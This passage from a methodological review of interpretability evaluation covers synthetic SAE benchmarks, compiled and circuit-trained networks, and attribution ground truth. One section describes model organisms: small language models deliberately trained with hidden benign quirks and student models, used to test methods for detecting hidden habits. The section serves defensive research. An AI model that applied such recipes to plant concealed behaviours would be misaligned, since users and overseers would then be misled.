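*SynthSAEBench* treats data with planted features as a lower-bound test. SAEs are designed for sparse sums of directions, so an SAE that fails on such data is unlikely to work on anything more complicated. The paper also reports that its data reproduce several patterns seen with real models. For example, in both settings, Matryoshka SAEs have good latents but poor reconstruction, and SAEs do worse than supervised probes.

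A single counterexample in synthetic data is enough to refute the general claim that good reconstruction implies recovered features. It is less convincing as a basis for predictions about a particular language model, because those predictions assume that the synthetic data are easier in every respect. Korznikov and colleagues assume this when they write that more realistic data would only make recovery harder. Their synthetic features are independent, which does make recovery easier, but they may also be more crowded than features in a real model.

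*SynthSAEBench* also goes too far in concluding that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training rather than the assumption of linear features. The experiment shows that SAEs have problems even when the assumption holds. Real models could add further problems by violating it.

### Why success counts for less

Good recovery on planted data establishes recovery only "for the chosen generator", as Shi and colleagues put it. For example, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features when they were equally common but 43% when they were not, although nothing else about the data had changed. A researcher who had tested only equally common features might have concluded that TopK solves the problem.

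Korznikov and colleagues dismiss TopK's success as an artifact of the simplified data, because on Gemma's activations their frozen baselines remained competitive with a fully trained TopK SAE. But that comparison can't show that TopK's advantage disappears on real activations, because it relies on the same metrics that they argue cannot detect whether an SAE has recovered the features. TopK was also ahead in their test on data from *SynthSAEBench*, which have correlations and a hierarchy. At an L0 of 20, the average best cosine between planted and learned features was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other three. It is still unknown whether TopK recovers more features in a language model.

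A generator can also happen to suit one method. The Matryoshka SAEs in *SynthSAEBench* had groups of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents. The data contain 128 trees, whose roots are the 128 most common features, so the smallest group has one latent per root. This match may have contributed to the Matryoshka SAEs' lead. They kept that lead on a version of the data with deeper trees, but that version also had 128 roots. The tests on first letters in Gemma, described earlier, are independent evidence that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption. Training Matryoshka SAEs with other group sizes on the synthetic data would show how much of their lead depends on the match.

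## Do tests on networks with known mechanisms carry over to ordinary models?

Some interpretability methods trace a computation through several layers. Synthetic activations can't test these methods, because no network computed those activations. So researchers also build whole networks whose mechanism or behaviour they know in advance.

### Compiling a program into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, present a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. One of their programs computes, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. With some variables renamed, it is:

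```
is_x     = (tokens == "x")
so_far   = select(indices, indices, <=)
fraction = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
```

The first line marks every x with 1 and every other token with 0. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones, and the third averages the marks over the selection. For the text "x a c x", the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

The compiler turns the first line into an MLP and the other two into one attention head, because only attention heads move information between tokens. Each activation has 14 coordinates. Twelve describe the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds the answer.

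A network like this can expose a mistaken inference. A linear probe for "this token is x" would be perfectly accurate from the input onwards, because one input coordinate already marks x. But the attention head reads only the copy that the MLP computes later, so someone who assumed that the network computes `is_x` where the probe first succeeds would get the wrong layer.

Compiled networks are very different from trained ones. Most compiled weights are zero, there are no normalisation layers, and each variable has coordinates that no other variable uses at any layer. A method that inspects one coordinate at a time would do very well on a compiled network and could still fail on a model whose features share coordinates. Lindner and colleagues therefore call tests on compiled models "a minimum bar".

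They also tried to make the networks more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the activations into fewer dimensions. The program above still worked with six dimensions. A compressed network for sorting was almost perfectly accurate too, but the sorting program no longer described it exactly. Its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the compiled network. The compiled network uses a separate coordinate for each position a token might move to, while the compressed one seems to store the position as a single number.

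### Training a network to follow a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train a new network to copy the mechanism of a compiled one, so that the weights are more natural. They assign each step of the compiled program to an attention head or MLP in the new network. During training, they apply the same interchange intervention, or swap, to both networks and penalise any difference between the two outputs.

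This penalty alone is too weak because it doesn't constrain the components outside the circuit. Suppose the program computes $3x+2$, and the new network outputs $A+B-C$ with $A=3x+2$ and $B=C=x$. Only $A$ belongs to the circuit, and swapping it always has the predicted effect, but swapping $B$ also changes the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore add a second penalty, for any change in the output when they swap a component outside the circuit.

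The collection has 85 networks for compiled tasks and one for a simplified version of the task with the two names. In the 17 that the paper evaluates, swapping a component outside the circuit usually had no effect on the output, and changed it at most 9% of the time. But in one network, setting the median component outside the circuit to zero changed the output in 75% of cases. This may be partly because the second penalty allows a component to add a constant, since swapping a constant has no effect. Gupta and colleagues note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable, but concede that the circuits may not be entirely correct.

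A comparison of five methods for finding circuits used 16 of the compiled-task networks and scored each method on how well it separated the circuit's connections from the network's other connections.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Goes through the connections and removes those that matter too little to the output | Best overall |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | Estimates every connection's effect from gradients averaged over several points | Statistically indistinguishable from ACDC |
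| Edgewise subnetwork probing | Learns which connections to switch off | Close third |
| Subnetwork probing | Learns which components to switch off | Clearly worse than ACDC (p ≈ 0.0004) |
| Edge attribution patching | Estimates every connection's effect from a single gradient | Poor |

Earlier comparisons relied mostly on circuits worked out by hand and had not found a clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. Such circuits are a doubtful standard for judging methods. In GPT-2, swapping the output of the first MLP changes the answer to the two-name task 99.9% of the time, yet the standard circuit found by hand leaves that MLP out.

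Gupta and colleagues found that gradients were very small in their networks with known mechanisms, possibly because they had trained the networks until every swap on the validation data gave the right result. The small gradients could explain why some gradient-based methods scored poorly. Because the training directly enforces the results of interventions, it may also favour ACDC, which intervenes on the network.

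The low p-value doesn't help with this, because it covers variation between tasks, and all 16 networks came from the same training method. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such simple networks will not give faithful results on large language models. I expect this to hold for many failures, but it may not hold for a method that fails because of unusually small gradients.

### One behaviour, seven training recipes

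Many safety researchers want to detect hidden habits in chatbots, but neither kind of network resembles a chatbot with such a habit. These researchers test their methods on model organisms, language models deliberately trained to behave in a known way. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked how much the results of these tests depend on how the model organisms are trained.

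The researchers chose three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military conversations. They trained each quirk into two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, using seven recipes. One recipe changed the data in the stage of normal training where the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. The other six came after normal training and used reply pairs, example conversations or documents, each either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. Extra runs with other data and other data orders brought the total to 61 models.

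A quirk might be easier to detect in a model that shows it more often, so the researchers adjusted the training until all versions of a quirk appeared at similar rates. They then applied four detection methods, mostly to the difference between the trained model's activations and the original model's.

One of these methods, the logit lens, converts an activation into next-token probabilities as if it were the model's final one. The score is the total probability of quirk-related words among the top 100. These are the results for submarines in OLMo:

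| Recipe | Replies to military prompts that mention submarines | Score, layer 14 | Score, layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply pairs within normal training | 80.5% | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| Reply pairs afterwards, mixed | 77.5% | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Reply pairs afterwards, alone | 74.9% | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Conversations, mixed | 76.6% | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Conversations, alone | 75.2% | 0.003 | 0.687 |

At layer 15, the highest score is about 20 times the lowest, and the model that mentioned submarines most often has the lowest. At layer 14, the model that scored highest at layer 15 scores lowest. The table leaves out the two recipes that used documents, because an investigator could partly guess the quirk from those models' ordinary replies.

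A second method uses an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words. Another model reads the descriptions and guesses the quirk, and it was right 41.1% of the time for the directly trained models. Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 student models, each a clean copy of one base model trained on replies from a quirky version of the other base model. For students of the directly trained models, the guesses were right only 16.3% of the time, although these students showed their quirks about as often as their teachers did.

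The detection rate was 5.6% for students whose teachers had learned from reply pairs. That may reflect almost no real detection, because in a control at one layer, the judge for one quirk accepted up to 6.4% of the guesses about models that had a different quirk.

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training on stylistically unnatural data leaves a trace, which student models don't inherit because they learn only from a teacher's replies. If so, a method's high score on directly trained models would partly reflect how well it detects that trace, and would be weak evidence that it can find a habit that arose in some other way.

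Other choices had less consistent effects. Mixing in unrelated data lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons on OLMo, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The order of the training data hardly mattered, but the researchers tested this only on the cake quirk, which was hard to detect with any recipe, so there was little room for variation. The models are small and the quirks benign, so the size of these effects in larger models is unknown.

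### Two meanings of ground truth

An answer key can describe the rule that generated the data or the rule the trained model follows. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) makes this distinction for attribution methods, such as saliency maps.

Suppose two species of artificial bird differ only in their beaks and tails, and the label depends on the beak. If the two features always vary together, a classifier may use the tail instead. An accurate explanation of the classifier should then highlight the tail, but it would fail a test that scores explanations against the labelling rule. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this conflict by using networks built by hand to follow the data's rule exactly. Its tests uncovered an implementation discrepancy in a popular attribution library, which matters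 for any network the library is used on.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues keep trained models and derive the key from their behaviour. For a part $S_j$ of the input $x$, the correct importance is the change in the model's output when they remove it,

$$g_j=f(x)-f(x\setminus S_j).$$

This works even for an inaccurate model. The classifier for bird outlines, which were converted into sequences of numbers, had an F1 of only 0.63, so the labelling rule would have described poorly what the classifier does.

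The key still depends on the intervention. For tables of numbers, "removing" a feature means lowering it by one hundredth of its range. For a smooth model, the resulting change in output is approximately

$$\frac{1}{100}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j},$$

which is the gradient up to a constant. Unsurprisingly, the plain gradient scored 0.98 out of 1 for similarity to the key, and the next best method 0.78. On bird silhouettes, where the intervention deletes a whole body part, the gradient scored 0.38. The near-perfect score therefore comes largely from how the researchers defined the right answer.

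### A measurement validated before use

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, validated their measurement before applying it to language models. They wanted to know whether a model represents "walk" as a verb by simply combining something for "walk" with something for verbs. They average the activations for each word $i$ in each grammatical class $c$ and split the result into four parts:

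$$M(i,c)=\mu+\alpha_i+\beta_c+\gamma_{ic}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_i$ is the effect of the word, and $\beta_c$ is the effect of the class. The interaction $\gamma_{ic}$ is the remainder, which is zero if changing from noun to verb shifts every word's activation by the same vector.

Noise alone would give $\gamma_{ic}$ a positive squared length, much as coin-toss labels gave a positive gap in the first example of a method artifact. Houghton and colleagues therefore estimate $\gamma_{ic}$ separately from two halves of the data and take the dot product of the two estimates, to which independent noise contributes zero on average.

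The first experiment used 252,000 sets of artificial activations with planted components. When the interaction made up 10% of the planted structure, the median estimate was about 10%. When there was no interaction, the test reported one about 5% of the time, which is its intended false-positive rate.

Next they trained small networks on artificial languages. In some of these languages, word and class made purely additive contributions to the scores of the next token. Networks with a ReLU layer nevertheless learned a representation in which word and class interacted in 45% of runs. ReLU can create an interaction from additive inputs. If two words contribute −1 and 1, and two classes also contribute −1 and 1, the sums are −2, 0, 0 and 2, which ReLU turns into 0, 0, 0 and 2. Changing from the first class to the second then has no effect on the output for the first word but adds 2 to the output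 for the second.

In six language models, the interaction made up 10% to 25% of the word and class structure for nouns and verbs at the final layer. Validation with planted components is good evidence that this interaction exists in the activations. It doesn't show that the models learned the interaction from anything special about "walk" as a verb, and Houghton and colleagues acknowledge that some of the interaction comes from the architecture. In the widest small networks trained on additive languages, the median interaction was only 0.6%, but those networks had a single hidden layer. A transformer trained on an additive language would be a fairer baseline.

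Houghton and colleagues also report that a probe can recover a word's class from the interaction with 80% to 94% accuracy. But with two classes, a word's two interaction vectors are exact opposites, so any interaction that is large compared with the noise will separate them. The result mostly confirms that the interaction is that large.

The small networks were also a poor guide to how much the word and class components overlap in the language models. The overlap was below chance in wide ReLU networks but 4 to 13 times chance in the language models, with larger multiples in wider models.

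### What would make a verdict transfer

A test network should match ordinary ones in the statistics that the method uses. Gupta and colleagues compared their networks with ordinary ones trained on the same tasks. In the example they show, the weights had a similar distribution. They also measured accuracy after deleting what ACDC rejected, and their networks followed the ordinary pattern more closely than compiled networks did. But networks trained without the second penalty, which do not implement the circuit properly, matched the ordinary ones slightly better than theirs did. For edge attribution patching, the statistic to compare is the size of the gradients, and the ordinary networks needed for this already exist.

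The verdict on a method should also hold across networks built from several independent recipes. Testing more networks from one recipe adds little evidence, because they can all share the same flaw, such as small gradients. The compiled networks and those in *InterpBench* are only partly independent, since most *InterpBench* networks copy compiled programs. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models from many recipes, including student models, and matching how often the behaviour appears. If a method ranks first across all of them, its lead is unlikely to come from traces left by one recipe.

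The remaining check is to test predictions on an ordinary model, whose true mechanism is unknown. Suppose two methods find different circuits for the same task in GPT-2. Researchers can look for swaps on which the two circuits predict different answers, record the predictions and then run the swaps. If the circuit from the method that did better on the test networks also predicts better here, that method's advantage has carried over for this task. Other circuits may still fit the results equally well.

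Researchers can test a claim about a hidden habit by checking the model's replies to new prompts. If a method indicates that an ordinary model favours Italian food, they can ask the model for dinner suggestions and count the Italian dishes. They should compare how often the method is right with how often an investigator is right after reading only the model's ordinary replies, because some habits are easy to guess without looking inside the model.
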